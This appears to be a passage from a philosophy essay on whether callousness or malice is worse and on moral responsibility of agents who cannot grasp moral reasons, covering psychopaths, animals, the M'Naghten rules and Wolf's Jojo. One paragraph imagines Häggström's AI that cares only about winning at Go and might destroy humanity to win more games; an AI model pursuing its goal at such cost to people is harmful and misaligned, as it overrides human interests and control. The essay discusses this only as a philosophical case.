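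Total callousness is also rarer than these examples suggest. In *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, Daniel Haybron argues that evil people have no good side and that morality moves them little or not at all. Williams's gangster would not count as evil on this view, because he is fond of his mother.

A better objection to equating callousness with malice starts from callous people who do no harm. The unfeeling surgeon who treats her patients well because she likes the work has never done anything evil. If an evil person is someone who regularly does evil, she isn't one. If it is enough to be disposed to do evil, she might be, since she would perhaps let a patient die for a large enough bribe. A sadist who longs to hurt people but is too cowardly to try may also go through life without harming anyone. Yet many philosophers would call him evil because of what he wants. (They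 make an exception for someone who can't help enjoying others' pain and is horrified by it, whom Calder thinks we should pity.)

The sadist's desire is objectionable whatever his circumstances, whereas the surgeon's lack of feeling leads to harm only if harm becomes useful to her. That is a good reason to think malice is the worse trait. But a callous act can still be worse than a malicious one. The driver who callously runs down pedestrians is surely more blameworthy than a man who once poisoned some roses out of malice.

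### Agents that cannot grasp moral reasons

All of these judgements assume that the agent is responsible for what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rattlesnakes can cause great harm but can't perform evil actions, because they are not moral agents. McGinn, in *The Uniformity of Evil*, argues that evil requires an understanding of what is good, which he thinks other animals lack. If that is right, even a dolphin that enjoyed hurting manatee calves would not be to blame for it, despite being inclined to harm them.

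People who understand moral rules but don't care about them are a harder case. Under the M'Naghten rules, a nineteenth-century English test for insanity, a defendant is legally insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Many philosophers think the same test works for moral responsibility, but they disagree about whether a psychopath knows that his acts are wrong. *Motivational internalists* hold that nobody can believe an act is wrong without being at least slightly inclined to avoid it. On their view, a psychopath who feels no such inclination knows only that other people have a rule against what he is doing. *Externalists* think that telling right from wrong takes intelligence but not concern, so on their view an intelligent psychopath does know that he is doing wrong.

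The outcome of the same dispute would determine whether we could blame Häggström's imaginary AI, which can reflect on ethics as well as any of us but cares only about winning at Go. An internalist would say that the AI has no real moral beliefs and would not be at fault if it destroyed humanity to win more games. An externalist could hold it responsible if it met the other conditions for being a moral agent.

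Upbringing may also prevent someone from grasping moral reasons. Susan Wolf imagines Jojo, the son of a brutal dictator who has people tortured on a whim. Jojo spends much of his childhood with his father, adopts his values and grows up to do the same. Wolf argues that we should not hold Jojo responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that torture is wrong. Unlike an indifferent agent, Jojo may well enjoy his cruelty, so her argument would excuse some malice as well as some indifference.

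Matthew Talbert defends the opposite view about psychopaths. He argues that a person can judge that someone else's suffering is no reason to stop, even if he can't see why morality condemns that judgement. The victim may then reasonably resent the psychopath's contempt, just as the man in Strawson's example resents the disregard of someone who treads on his hand. This reply is more persuasive about Jojo than about a snake, because a snake makes no judgements about suffering.

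Excusing an agent doesn't make it any less dangerous. Courts commonly send killers they find legally insane to secure hospitals, and farmers build fences to keep out wolves they don't blame.
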